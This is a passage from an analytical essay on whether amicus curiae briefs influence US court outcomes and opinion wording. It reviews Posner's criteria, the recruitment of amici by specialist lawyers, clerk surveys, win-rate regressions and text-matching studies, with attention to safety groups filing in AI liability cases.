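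Under Posner's test, a brief must offer "ideas, arguments, theories, insights, facts, or data" that the parties' briefs lack. He thought this most likely when a party has inadequate representation, when the ruling could affect another case in which the amicus has a direct interest, or when the amicus has a unique perspective or specific information. Kearney and Merrill associate negative views of amicus briefs with the attitudinal model, but Posner's test comes from the legal model. He did concede to the political scientists that where texts and precedents leave a question open, the judge's values, temperament and even emotions are likely to affect the answer.

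Most appeals judges have not followed him. *Judicial Attitudes Towards Amicus Briefs*, a post on a law professors' blog, calls his position the minority view and says that federal appeals courts generally let amici file. Two colleagues did join one of his three opinions on the subject, according to Volokh, the blog's founder. His own court was later more receptive to such briefs. In *Prairie Rivers Network v. Dynegy Midwest Generation, LLC*, Scudder (2020) wrote that judges asked whether amicus briefs add value usually answer "sometimes; it depends". The Illinois State Bar Association's *Prairie River Network v. Dynegy Midwest Generation, LLC* (2020) records that he admitted three briefs in that pollution case because each added something, such as a history of Illinois groundwater regulation.

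Posner's test matters more in district courts, where the judge has to decide whether to let an amicus file. A federal district judge in Washington, DC, quoted Posner on this point in 2019. But a strict test can keep useful information from a court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use a commercial algorithm's risk score when sentencing someone. It refused a brief from the company that made the algorithm, although the lawyers on both sides could say little about how the algorithm worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson thought the court should have accepted the brief.

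His criticism would not have excluded Lederman's brief, which argued that both parties had misread the statute. But the criticism is a good reason to doubt the value of the average brief. A safety organisation can test its own draft by deleting everything the party it supports has already argued. If little remains, it should not file.

### How specialist lawyers choose the Court's friends

*The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016) lists the officers' brief in *Grutter* among those that Supreme Court specialists recruited and designed, though the officers appeared to be outsiders volunteering something the parties had little reason to say. Justices at the oral argument called it the "Carter Phillips brief", after a famous Supreme Court advocate, but Phillips's law partner, Virginia Seitz, had written it. Some justices evidently associated the brief with the lawyer they knew.

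Larsen and Devins, who teach law at William & Mary, interviewed 26 specialist lawyers from law firms, law school clinics, interest groups and government offices. Together, the lawyers had argued more than 400 cases before the Court. The interviews suggest that many briefs that look spontaneous are part of a campaign that a party's legal team has planned.

Before the Court agrees to hear a case, the lawyer seeking a hearing may ask outside groups to tell the justices that the question is important. If the Court takes the case, a lawyer known as the "amicus wrangler" works out which points would sound better coming from someone other than the client, finds groups to make them, and often finds each group an experienced Supreme Court lawyer. An "amicus whisperer" then keeps the briefs from overlapping and discourages weak ones.

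The disclosure rule limits how much the party's lawyers can contribute to an amicus brief, because the amicus must say whether they wrote any of it. Specialists disagree about where editing becomes writing. One was willing to comment in the margin of a draft but not to change its sentences. Some teams avoid the problem by giving the job to a lawyer who doesn't represent the party and can therefore edit more freely.

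*Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), a small case, shows how a party's lawyer can arrange a friend-of-the-court brief. Fane Lozman owned a floating home in Florida, and the Court had to decide whether it was a "vessel" under maritime law. His lawyer, Jeffrey Fisher of Stanford, wanted to show that floating homes in general are more like houses than boats, which was easier to see in Seattle and in Sausalito, California. Associations of floating-home owners in both places were interested but couldn't afford to take part. Fisher asked a friend at a law firm for help, and the friend found a young colleague from Sausalito, a former Supreme Court clerk, who would write the brief for free. When Fisher told the associations he had an author, they agreed to take part. The brief came up at oral argument, and Justice Breyer cited it in the majority opinion for the point that many states treat floating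 homes like ordinary ones.

In a famous case, the problem is too many briefs. Neal Katyal represented a Guantanamo detainee in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a challenge to military trials that attracted more than 150 proposed briefs. He spent hundreds of hours talking groups out of filing and ended up with 37 briefs, each labeled by topic on its cover. Katyal could also refuse consent to a brief, but parties' lawyers have not been able to do that at the Supreme Court since 2023, so today he would have to rely on persuasion.

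Soliciting and coordinating amici can be expensive, and in one dispute over legal fees the bill for it came to more than $531,000. Yet the lawyers who write the briefs often charge little or nothing, because Supreme Court work brings their firms prestige, recruits and better-paid appeals. Larsen and Devins counted the filings of 31 leading firms from July 2013 to October 2015 and found 304 amicus briefs and 113 briefs filed as a party's lead counsel. A group with no budget can therefore get an excellent lawyer if it has something to say that the lawyer's side needs. In *The Benefits of Being Wrangled* (2016), an Above the Law column, a public-interest lawyer observes that elite practitioners know how much such groups like signing briefs and use this to benefit their clients.

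Larsen and Devins cite a Reuters investigation which found that 66 of the about 17,000 lawyers who had business before the Court were involved in 43% of the cases the justices chose to decide from 2004 to 2012. Thirty-one of the 66 had once worked for a justice. Reuters also interviewed eight of the nine justices, and they largely welcomed these specialist lawyers. Justice Thomas said that he and his colleagues will vote against hearing a case if they think the lawyering is bad.

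Larsen and Devins admit that the system is clubby and that people who can pay for the best advocates may get more of the justices' attention. They still defend it, because a lawyer who will be back before the Court next month has a strong reason not to mislead it. Larsen had earlier collected examples of amicus briefs that gave the justices unreliable facts, and none came from a member of this elite. This is a fair argument that the system discourages false statements, but a much weaker one that it discourages omissions, because lawyers who recruit amici look for experts whose knowledge helps the client. Lawyers for a family suing an AI company would probably not welcome a paragraph from a safety researcher they had recruited on how hard the problem is to fix. Companies can already afford the specialist advocates, and industry groups file in AI cases too.

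Larsen and Devins's study is better evidence of how lawyers recruit amici than of whether the recruiting works, because its sources run the system and have an interest in believing that it works. Larsen and Devins wrote on SCOTUSblog that nobody can say for sure whether the briefs change outcomes.

### What former clerks say they read

The justices' law clerks, who usually stay for a year, sort through the briefs first. Lynch interviewed 70 former clerks who had served between 1966 and 2001, including at least three from the chambers of every justice then on the Court. Not every clerk answered every question, so some of the interview percentages are based on slightly fewer than 70 clerks.

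| What the former clerks said | Share |
|---|---|
| They at least skimmed every amicus brief | 83% |
| They gave briefs from the Solicitor General, the federal government's Supreme Court lawyer, special attention | 70% |
| They did the same for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | 33% |
| They did the same for states and local governments | 21% |
| They gave no group special attention | 13% |
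| A well-known lawyer's name would make them look more carefully | 88% |
| A prominent academic's name would do so | 88% |
| Five or six groups signing together would do so | 30% |
| The same number would do so if some were not usual allies | 86% |
| Social science data would make them pay more attention | 54% |
| Social science data would make them pay less attention | 25% |

These answers support the claim that some filers get more attention than others, though that attention may be very brief. One clerk, who learned to judge a brief in sixty seconds, said that a brief by a famous author got two minutes instead of one, but after that it had to be useful. Another clerk suspected that the more prominent the lawyer on the cover, the less of the brief that lawyer had written. Political scientists have since tested whether a filer's standing also affects votes, and Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson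 and Hitt (2013) doubt that all amici have equal influence.

The clerks' answers fit the interest-group model poorly. If justices wanted to know which way organised opinion leaned, their clerks should have cared how many groups signed a brief, but half said the number alone would make no difference. They cared much more about who signed. Almost nine in ten would have looked more closely at a brief from groups that normally disagree, such as the Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. A brief in which an AI developer and a safety group agreed on a liability rule might get the same attention.

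The usefulness of briefs also depended on the type of case. Most of the clerks (56%) said briefs helped most in technical or obscure areas of law, such as tax, patents and pensions, where the clerks knew little and the stakes for an industry could be huge. Another 14% volunteered that briefs were unhelpful in constitutional cases, which attract the most briefs. One said that the briefs in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 abortion case, "did not make one bit of difference". This suggests that an AI group's brief is more likely to help in a case about the meaning of a product liability statute than in one about the First Amendment.

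Only one of the 70 said that amicus briefs were never useful. Another thought they gave little help about 90% of the time, which is close to Posner's view.

A new filer can eventually earn clerks' recognition. About three of the clerks listed the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, the group behind the decisive argument in *Teague*, among the organisations whose briefs they always read with extra care. Others named its legal director, Kent Scheidegger, alongside former Solicitors General. The foundation earned this recognition by filing good briefs on one subject for years. Lynch suggests that small groups can take a quicker route by joining a brief led by an organisation the clerks already trust.

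### How far to trust the answers

Lynch could not draw a random sample because no public list of former clerks existed. The names came from referrals and from searches of law firms, law faculties and legal newspapers, and the account of the method includes no response rate. Many of the former clerks had gone on to write amicus briefs for a living and might not want to say that the work is pointless, although Lynch asked them to answer as they would have when they were clerks.

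Self-reports could also be wrong in the other direction. The clerks may have understated how much reputation counted, because it is more respectable to say you judged a brief by its content than by the name on the cover. They were also describing their own reading, and many said their justices read fewer briefs than they did. Even careful reading of a brief does not show that it changed a vote.

The figures are also old. The median clerk in the sample served in the 1993 term, when Kearney and Merrill counted an average of just under five amicus briefs per argued case. Cases docketed in the 2024 term drew more than 17. A clerk who could skim every brief in 1993 may now have to choose which ones to read, and looking for familiar names would be an easy way to choose.

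Linda Simard, a law professor, surveyed federal judges for a 2008 study, which Larsen and Devins cite for two theories of what amicus briefs are for. One is that judges use them to gauge opinion among the groups a ruling would affect, and the other is that judges want information the parties have not supplied. Lynch's clerks mostly talked as if they wanted information. Judges could reasonably want both, but might be less willing to admit that they use briefs to gauge opinion.

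### Judges who have not made up their minds

Defenders of amicus briefs reply that briefs need to matter only when enough judges are undecided, and those may be the cases that make new law. *Friendly Fire*, a study of the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Roberts, offers some support for this. It found that moderate justices responded more than their ideologically extreme colleagues when one side had more amicus briefs, though the justices' own attitudes were still the best predictor of their votes.

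A moderate justice is not necessarily undecided, though. Someone in the middle of the Court on abortion may have firm views about copyright, and someone at the edge may have none. The reply also can't be tested if people call a judge undecided only after a brief seems to have worked. Testing it requires signs that an observer could see beforehand, such as lower courts disagreeing in ways that don't follow party lines, or both sides skipping a question the judges need to answer. In *Trump v. Illinois*, the justices gave an even better sign by asking for more briefing.

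Both kinds of sceptic are thinking mainly of the Supreme Court, and their arguments are somewhat weaker for lower courts. Kearney and Merrill cite research that found relatively little difference overall between district judges appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, with bigger gaps on controversial subjects such as race, religion and privacy. The specialists who recruit amici also concentrate on the Supreme Court, although some have started recruiting for prominent appeals. A district judge with two amicus briefs and a question about AI that no court has answered could be easier to inform than nine justices with twenty briefs. But a district judge can also refuse to let amici file, as Posner did.

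## Whether briefs change who wins

The Supreme Court tends to overturn the rulings it agrees to review. When nobody files an amicus brief, the petitioner, who asked the Court to review the case, wins about 60% of the time. The respondent, who won in the court below, wins 37%, and the remaining cases end in mixed results. Kearney and Merrill calculated these rates from their database of 6,141 argued cases. A group that always supported petitioners would therefore be on the winning side more often than not, even if its briefs had no effect.

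Kearney and Merrill therefore used the 60% rate as a benchmark. Petitioners with amicus support beat it by less than one percentage point. Respondents gained more from amicus support, since petitioners won just under 53% of the time against them. These are averages over briefs, so a case with twenty briefs counts twenty times. Kearney and Merrill suspect that the difference comes from the parties' lawyers. A petitioner usually needs a very good lawyer to get a case heard, whereas a respondent may keep the lawyer who won in the lower court, who may have no Supreme Court experience. An amicus can then add more that the respondent's lawyer left out. But amici may also prefer to support respondents whose victory in the lower court was well reasoned, in which case the briefs did not cause the difference.

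Kearney and Merrill also tested whether one-sided support sways the justices. The effect should be clearest in cases like *Jaffee*, the psychotherapy case in which fourteen briefs supported one side and none the other. They found no other such case in fifty years, so they looked at smaller advantages. The table shows how many percentage points the petitioner's win rate moved towards the supported side when the other side had no briefs.

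| Briefs on the supported side | Supporting petitioner, all cases | Supporting respondent, all cases | Supporting petitioner, Solicitor General not involved | Supporting respondent, Solicitor General not involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| Two | 11 | 10 | 19 | 24 |
| Three or more | −1 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

One brief seems to help and two seem to help more, but with three or more most of the benefit disappears. Kearney and Merrill's best guess is that cases with several briefs are more often famous controversies, in which the justices rely less on legal argument. But several of the figures in the two right-hand columns rest on only 40 to 60 cases, so a few unusual results could have produced the pattern. When Kearney and Merrill accounted separately for four frequent filers (the Solicitor General, the ACLU, the AFL-CIO and the states), having more briefs from everyone else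 no longer made a statistically significant difference, meaning chance could explain any difference that remained.

Opposing briefs may also cancel each other out. In the 2,287 cases with at least two briefs, the most common difference between the number of briefs on each side was zero. Kearney and Merrill compare this to an arms race, in which groups file because they expect their rivals to. If so, a group could be right to file even without a visible advantage, because otherwise the other side's briefs would go unanswered.

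### One hundred invented cases

None of these comparisons can show whether a brief persuaded the court or the group filing it chose a case its side was already likely to win. An invented example shows how large an error this can cause.

Suppose the Court hears 100 cases and amicus briefs have no effect. In 50 cases, the petitioner has a strong argument and wins 80% of the time. In the other 50, the petitioner has a weak argument and wins 40% of the time. Petitioners therefore win 60 of the 100 cases, which matches their actual win rate. Amici like to back winners and are fairly good at spotting them, so they support the petitioner in 40 of the strong cases and only 10 of the weak ones.

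| Petitioner's argument | Cases with amicus support | Petitioner wins | Cases without amicus support | Petitioner wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Weak | 10 | 4 (40%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| All | 50 | 36 (72%) | 50 | 24 (48%) |

Petitioners with amicus support win 24 percentage points more often than those without it, but this gap could exist even if the briefs had no effect on the outcomes.

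Comparing cases of similar strength removes the gap, because petitioners with strong cases win 80% of the time with or without support, and those with weak cases win 40% either way. But court records don't measure the strength of an argument, so researchers have to use stand-ins, such as the justices' politics or the parties' wealth. If a stand-in sorted 80% of the invented cases correctly, with its mistakes spread evenly, the false gap would shrink only from 24 points to about 18.

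The first statistical study of the question, a 1971 dissertation by Steven Puro that Kearney and Merrill summarise, found that amici had supported the winning side 55% of the time between 1920 and 1966. Puro did not attribute this to the briefs, because the Court had leaned liberal in those years and the groups that filed most often wanted liberal rulings. In 1993 Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan compared 132 pairs of similar cases. In each pair, interest groups supported only one party in one case, and neither party had amicus support in the other. The parties with support won about as often as those without it. This counts against a large effect, but Kearney and Merrill point out that the matching was crude, because it treated all disputes between unions and employers as the same issue.

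Selection can also hide a real effect. Kearney and Merrill cite a study in which lawyers for poor clients did worse in the Supreme Court when amici supported them. This was probably because amici turned up for the hardest cases, not because their briefs hurt the clients. If the briefs helped a little, a comparison of win rates would have missed it.

The same difficulty affects petitions for certiorari, which succeed much more often when private amici support them. Here, though, there is better reason to think that the briefs contribute to that success. Gregory Caldeira and John Wright, whose 1988 study Kearney and Merrill cite, concluded that "justices pay close attention to the demands of outside parties" when choosing cases. At this stage the justices want to know whether a dispute matters to anyone besides the parties, and the fact that someone paid for a brief is evidence that it does,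 whatever the brief says. Black (2018), a dissertation on the federal appeals courts, also links amicus briefs there to a greater chance of a later petition to the Supreme Court. Getting a case heard doesn't guarantee a win, but petitioners usually do win, so a group that likes the ruling below has reason to hope that the Court never takes the case.

### The Solicitor General's record

The Solicitor General has by far the best record of any amicus that Kearney and Merrill examined. When the office supported the petitioner (578 cases), the petitioner's win rate was 17 points above the benchmark. When it supported the respondent (296 cases), the petitioner's win rate was 26 points below. The ACLU's support was associated with a gain of 6 points for petitioners and almost none for respondents. The AFL-CIO's was associated with a gain of 14 points for respondents but only 3 for petitioners, and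 the states' with gains of 5 and 9 points.

Kearney and Merrill used logistic regression to check whether other features of the cases explained these differences. The method starts with a constant, adds a coefficient for each feature a case has, and converts the total, *s*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). For a case with none of the features in their model, the total is just the constant, 0.3339, and the petitioner has a 58% chance of winning. Support from the Solicitor General adds 0.8418, which raises the total to 1.1757 and the petitioner's chance to 76%. If the Solicitor General supports the respondent instead, the petitioner's chance falls to 34%.

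Results stated as odds are easy to misread. The Solicitor General's support multiplies the petitioner's odds of winning by 2.3, from about 1.4 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1. Kearney and Merrill write at one point that this makes a win "twice as likely", which is wrong, since the probability rises only from about 58% to about 76%.

The results establish little about ordinary filers. In the fuller model, when the only brief supports the petitioner and comes from someone other than the four frequent filers, the petitioner's chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. The margin of error runs from a 5-point decrease to a 7-point increase. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with one large enough that many litigants would pay for it.

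It is unclear how much of the Solicitor General's success comes from persuasion. The justices attribute it to the office's reputation for stating the law accurately, and they often invite the office to file, which suggests that they want its view. But the office also chooses which side to support, and Kearney and Merrill note that a frequent filer might protect its credibility by siding with the likely winner. The political scientist Kevin McGuire found that the Solicitor General did no better than other lawyers with as much Supreme Court experience. If he is right, a private group can get part of the same advantage by hiring an experienced Supreme Court lawyer.

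These figures end in 1995, and a later Court may defer to the government less. But the Solicitor General's advantage over other filers is so large that a safety-focused organisation with a good argument might do better to persuade that office to adopt it than to file its own brief. This would work only if the administration wanted the same result.

### What statistical controls add

Collins asked whether briefs help the side they support, and if so, whether the justices use them to gauge opinion or to get information. Adding names to a brief should help if the justices are gauging opinion. If they want information, an additional brief should help but additional signatures should not.

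Collins tested whether briefs change who wins, using more than 4,800 cases from 1953 to 1985. He controlled for the Solicitor General's position, the parties' resources, the political leanings of the Court and of the ruling under review, whether the case had arrived through certiorari, and whether lower courts had disagreed on the issue. The number of briefs had a small effect, but the number of organisations that signed them had no detectable effect. A single unopposed brief raised a petitioner's chance of winning by slightly less than two percentage points and a respondent's by slightly more, so if Collins is right, one more brief changes the winner in about one case in fifty. Arguing a position that matched the Court's own politics raised the chance of winning by about ten points.

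An advantage of three briefs also helped less when both sides had many. The petitioner's predicted chance of winning was 77.1% with three briefs against none, and 74.8% with twelve against nine. Few cases in those decades had 21 briefs, so the second figure is an extrapolation. But if it is roughly right, the two-point estimate is too high for today's Court, where cases attract many more briefs. The older studies found the clearest gains when a party had the only brief in the case, which is now rare.

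In *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, a 1989 abortion case, the two sides had different ideas about what would impress the justices. Abortion-rights supporters filed 31 briefs backed by 335 organisations, while their opponents filed 47 briefs backed by 85. The Court upheld Missouri's restrictions. One case proves nothing, particularly one about abortion, but the result is consistent with Collins's finding on signatures.

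His explanation of why briefs have an effect is less well supported than his finding that they do. He counted briefs without examining their content, and assumed that the side with more briefs had supplied more information. He acknowledges that the justices might instead see an additional brief as a sign that someone cared enough to pay for it, whereas signing another group's brief costs almost nothing.

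Collins also checked whether amici tend to support the side that is already likely to win. He used his model, without the amicus variables, to predict the winner of each case, and then counted the briefs on each side. Predicted winners had 0.619 briefs on average and predicted losers had 0.615. This is good evidence that filers did not simply follow the obvious signs, such as a conservative Court reviewing a liberal ruling. It is much weaker evidence about subtler signs, because the model predicted poorly. Even with the amicus variables included, it made only about 6% fewer errors than guessing that the petitioner would win every time. An experienced lawyer who had read the parties' briefs could have known a good deal that the model left out, and advised clients to file accordingly.

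More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Assessing the Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Roberts Court* (2018) covers all 793 full-opinion decisions in the 2005 to 2014 terms and the justices' 7,135 votes in them. It uses logistic regression to predict whether each vote was liberal or conservative, controlling for the justice's ideology, the lower court's ruling and the federal government's role. Briefs appeared to influence justices across the political spectrum. The effect was only slightly greater for moderates, which gives limited support to the idea that briefs mainly influence the justices in the middle. The 7,135 votes also provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes would. The justices in a case read the same briefs and consider the same law, so anything the controls leave out will tend to push many of their votes in the same direction.

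### Whether it matters who signs

In *Knox v. SEIU* (2012), non-members of a California public-sector union objected to paying a special fee for its political campaigns. Two amicus briefs supported the union and one supported the non-members, filed by the Pacific Legal Foundation, the Cato Institute and a third group. That brief asked the Court to go further than either party had suggested, and five justices did. *Quality Over Quantity* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt, 2013) uses the case to argue that counting briefs is not enough, because some filers have more influence than others. The five justices may have agreed with those groups before reading the brief.

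To measure an organisation's weight, Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues drew a network for each decade, linking any two organisations that signed the same brief. They gave each organisation a score, called eigenvector centrality, proportional to the total score of the organisations it was linked to. A group therefore scores higher for signing with a well-connected partner than with an isolated one. The researchers used the score of the most central signatory on each side of a case to help predict more than 42,000 votes from 1946 to 2001.

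When liberals had at least three more briefs than conservatives, the scores made no detectable difference. In the other cases, which were much more common, a two-standard-deviation increase in the leading conservative group's score lowered the chance of a liberal vote by about 3 percentage points. The same increase for the leading liberal group raised it by about 1 point. The second effect is small partly because justices reacted in opposite directions. As the leading liberal group went from the lowest score to the highest, a fairly liberal justice's chance of voting for the liberal side rose from 74% to 83%, while a fairly conservative justice's fell from 46% to 39%. The researchers suggest that conservative justices took a prominent liberal group's support for a side as a sign to oppose it.

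Safety-focused organisations, most of which do not yet have a clear partisan label at the Court, could lose votes as well as win them by joining with a famous ally.

The scores probably don't measure standing with the justices, though. Five railroads share the top score in the 1930s, the most central filers of the 1950s include the perfume and cosmetics firms Chanel and Charles of the Ritz, and electricity companies lead in the 1970s. When many companies sign the same brief, they all look central, because each one gets credit for its connection to the others. The justices are unlikely to have stopped recognising the ACLU's name between the 1980s and the 2000s, yet its score fell from the highest of any group to almost zero. The researchers still place it among the top tenth of groups.

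Comparing only balanced cases removes one distortion, since neither side can win by number of briefs alone, but it does not solve the selection problem. A well-connected group has good lawyers and can wait for a promising case, while its opponent in a balanced case may have taken whatever case was available.

### Software that reads the briefs

Most of these studies only count briefs, but Sim, Routledge and Smith (2014), in *The Utility of Text*, tried to account for what the briefs say. They built on a common voting model that gives each justice a position on a scale from liberal to conservative and each case two numbers. One number describes how attractive the petitioner's side is to all the justices, and the other describes how strongly the case divides them by ideology.

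Sim and colleagues used software to sort phrases in the briefs into 30 topics, and gave each justice a separate position on every topic. In their model, the parties' briefs set a case's starting mix of topics, and the amicus briefs could shift it. They also assumed that amici write to win as many votes as possible, but that a brief is harder to write the further it strays from the parties' topics. They applied the model to 2,074 cases from 1990 to 2012, 1,531 of which had amicus briefs.

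This approach lets researchers delete briefs from the model and recalculate the votes. Sim and colleagues did so for *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the 2012 case on President Obama's health insurance law. With no amicus briefs, the model predicted that every justice except Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor would favour the law's challengers. When the researchers put back only the briefs supporting the government, the predictions for several justices, including Anthony Kennedy, moved towards the government. In the actual decision, Kennedy voted to strike the law down, and Chief Justice Roberts cast the deciding vote to uphold it.

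They also calculated that the best amicus brief for the government would have spent 80% of its text on Congress's power over interstate commerce. But five justices, including Roberts, rejected that argument for the requirement to buy insurance, and Roberts upheld the requirement as a tax.

The model's overall accuracy is also modest. In cases held back for testing, it correctly predicted whether two justices would vote together 74.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% from assuming that every decision would be unanimous. It could not predict which side each group of justices would take, so the 74.2% does not measure how well it predicts winners. Sim and colleagues also ranked 16 justices by how much the amicus briefs helped explain their votes. O'Connor ranked last, although she had devoted a paragraph of *Grutter* to the retired officers' argument.

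Analyzing the briefs' text does not remove the selection effect either. Amici write about the subjects they expect the justices to care about. If they guess correctly, removing their briefs from a model can seem to change votes that would have been the same without them. Sim and colleagues warn that their ranking of the justices does not establish causation and list other simplifications, such as ignoring the filers' reputations and treating the tenth brief as no less useful than the first.

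A convincing test would need cases in which a brief was filed or missed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the case, such as a lawyer falling ill just before the deadline. Such accidents are rare and hard to find in court records. The controlled studies can reasonably rule out the idea that an ordinary brief often decides a Supreme Court case, but they can't distinguish a two-point effect from no effect.

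### Appeals courts, state courts and trial courts

Most AI disputes are far from reaching the Supreme Court, and there is less research on other courts. In *Judges and Friends*, Collins and Martinek used their own dataset on the federal courts of appeals and found that amicus briefs influence judges' votes, but that the effect depends on the judge's ideology. According to Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues' description of the results, conservative judges responded to larger numbers of briefs from either side, while liberal judges did not. In the Supreme Court, by contrast, prominent liberal groups seemed to make conservative justices less receptive. A safety organisation therefore has no strong reason to assume that its brief will backfire before a conservative appeals panel.

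Black studied the same courts from 2003 to 2010 and found that the amount of information amici provided mattered more than what kind of group they were, which is encouraging for newcomers. He also found that groups choose their cases strategically, partly to sustain their own organisations, so the selection effect applies here too.

State courts matter because product liability is mostly state law. Songer and Ashlyn Kuersten studied the supreme courts of Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina from 1983 to 1990. According to Kearney and Merrill, the pair found that amicus support was associated with an increase of up to 30% in litigants' success. Songer had found no effect in the US Supreme Court, and he and Kuersten did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that state judges receive fewer briefs and more often see parties with overstretched lawyers. Another is that amici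 in state courts were better at choosing litigants who were already likely to win.

Jenna Becker Kane's 2017 study of more than 14,000 votes by state supreme court judges gives some support to the first explanation. PoliSciData summarises her main finding as broad support for the theory that briefs give judges useful information in complex cases. She also found that judges who face competitive elections respond differently to briefs in politically contentious areas. Many state judges must win elections to keep their seats, and a case about a chatbot and a teenager's death could easily come up in a campaign. The judge in such a case may consider how voters will see the ruling as well as the research in the brief.

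The most relevant study by subject is Bunting and Stein's, which covers amicus briefs they collected by hand from business cases in New York, California, Delaware, Texas and Nevada between 2005 and 2022. They define business law to include product liability and consumer law, which cover many of the claims people bring against AI companies. Two thirds of the 1,137 briefs came from what they call lobbying groups, which include public-interest advocates as well as trade associations. Trade associations filed nearly three quarters of those. The US Chamber of Commerce filed 77 briefs, more than twice as many as anyone else. The ten most active groups also include the Product Liability Advisory Council, which Bunting and Stein class as a business association, and the Consumer Attorneys of California.

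The side that a lobbying group supported won 55.9% of the time, compared with 49.5% for sides supported by other filers. Bunting and Stein conclude that lobbying groups are good at amicus work, but the figures do not show that the groups' briefs changed any results. The comparison leaves out cases in which nobody filed. Trade associations also usually support companies, which can afford good lawyers and might have won anyway. Bunting and Stein report that the gap was statistically significant in a regression, but it is fairly small for a sample of 893 results, and chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size in the raw counts.

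The study is more useful for identifying likely opponents. A safety organisation that files in a California product liability appeal can expect to face business groups that have filed there many times before, whether or not that experience helps their side win.

All of these studies cover appellate courts, and their results do not transfer easily to trial courts, where most AI cases are. A win is harder to define there. A company may lose its motion to dismiss, win most of the case at summary judgment and then settle the rest on secret terms, and an amicus may have filed on only one of those rulings. Trial judges also decide alone, so there are no colleagues' votes to compare with theirs. Because amicus briefs are rare in district courts, a judge who accepts one may read it more carefully than a justice's clerk who has seventeen to read. But the judges who accept briefs are probably those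 who already want outside help, so a researcher who compared trials with and without briefs would have to account for the judge's choice to accept a brief as well as the filer's choice to submit one.

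## Whether briefs change what opinions say

A chatbot developer can win a lawsuit and still regret the opinion if the judge explains in it why companies should test for the kind of failure the other side described. Research on who wins would count the case only as a win for the developer.

Briefs and opinions are public, so researchers can compare their wording directly. The hard part is working out where a shared sentence came from.

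### How software finds shared wording

Researchers use the term "text reuse" for wording that a brief and an opinion share. Many of them measure it with WCopyfind, a free program for detecting student plagiarism, which searches the two documents for strings of words that occur in both. The researcher sets the minimum length of a match, usually six words, and how much editing to allow. A common setting lets the program skip over one or two changed words if at least 80% of the string still matches. The program reports the percentage of the opinion that consists of matched strings.

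Some matches between a brief and an opinion aren't evidence of influence, because lawyers share stock phrases and both documents may quote the same statute or earlier case. Careful researchers remove shared quotations and phrases that already appear in older cases, or at least try to adjust for them statistically.

Suppose an outside group files a brief in a chatbot case, and the judge writes a 300-word opinion that resembles the brief in a few places.

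| Amicus brief | Opinion | Words matched | Source of the resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A developer can remove this hazard by changing one setting before release." | "The company did not remove this hazard by changing one setting before release." | 9 | The judge took the phrase from the brief |
| "The plaintiff bears the burden of proving that the product was defective." | The same sentence | 12 | Both copied it from an earlier case |
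| "A warning is no substitute for a repair." | "A company that could have fixed the fault cannot rely on having disclosed it." | 0 | The judge took the argument from the brief and reworded it |

With a six-word minimum, the program counts 21 matching words, or 7% of the opinion. Twelve of those words are a false match, because the judge would have used the sentence about the burden of proof even without the brief. Removing it leaves nine words, or 3%. Raising the minimum to ten words would make the measurement worse, because the program would keep the false match and discard the real one. At either setting, it misses the argument about warnings, which may be the most useful thing the judge got from the brief.

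In the newsletter Law and Courts (2022), the political scientist Morgan Hazelton describes early measures of overlap as relatively blunt. Newer studies often compare the vocabulary of whole documents. One method, tf-idf, multiplies a word's frequency in a document by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, this multiplier is zero for a word that appears in all of them and about 4.6 for a word that appears in only ten. The researcher then calculates the cosine similarity of two documents' weights, which is 1 if they use the weighted words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. This method can detect some paraphrases, but it can give a high score to two documents that use the same words to argue opposite positions.

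### What the justices borrow

*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (Collins, Corley and Hamner 2015) is the most detailed study of amicus wording. It uses the text-matching program WCopyfind to compare 2,016 amicus briefs with the 229 majority opinions in the same cases, from the 2002 to 2004 terms. On average, a brief's wording matched 2.7% of the opinion, or about 300 words, and about a fifth of the briefs matched nothing. Earlier studies had put the average match at 9.8% for the parties' briefs and 4.3% for lower federal court opinions.

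The highest match was 35%, for a federal government brief in a case about Connecticut's sex-offender registry. The highest among private filers was 17%, for an AFL-CIO brief in an employment discrimination case.

Collins, Corley and Hamner told the program to skip case citations but left in passages that a brief and an opinion both quoted. Their statistical model controls for how much each brief repeated the party's brief, the lower courts' opinions and the other amicus briefs on its side. The 2.7% figure is not adjusted for that repetition, so it includes wording that the justices could have found elsewhere. The figures for different briefs also overlap, so ten briefs that each match 2.7% of an opinion do not account for 27% of it.

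Justices rarely repeated amici's words in order to reject them. A check of 60 randomly sampled briefs found this in only seven of 1,032 matched phrases.

The table shows which factors are associated with more or less borrowing in their model, relative to a typical brief that matches 1.8% of the opinion. For factors measured on a scale, such as length, the figure is for an increase of one standard deviation.

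| Feature of the brief or case | Change in the matched share of the opinion |
|---|---|
| The Solicitor General filed the brief | +135% |
| A private group that clerks said they read with extra care filed it | +24% |
| A state filed it | +13% |
| It repeats more of the supported party's brief | +30% |
| It repeats more of the lower courts' opinions | +9% |
| It repeats more of the other amicus briefs on its side | +5% |
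| Its reasoning is clearer | +13% |
| Its sentences are shorter | +6% |
| Its position is closer to the opinion author's ideology | +4% |
| It is longer | +37% |
| The case has more amicus briefs | −19% |
| The justices spoke more at oral argument, a sign of an important case | −31% |

These are relative changes. For example, the Solicitor General's advantage raises the match from 1.8% to 4.3% of the opinion. The result for ideology is small and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

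The measures of clarity and plain language are weak evidence of whether an argument is sound. The researchers measured clarity with software that counts long words and words in categories such as causation, certainty and negation. They measured plain language by average sentence length. A brief that made a false claim about AI in short, confident sentences could score well.

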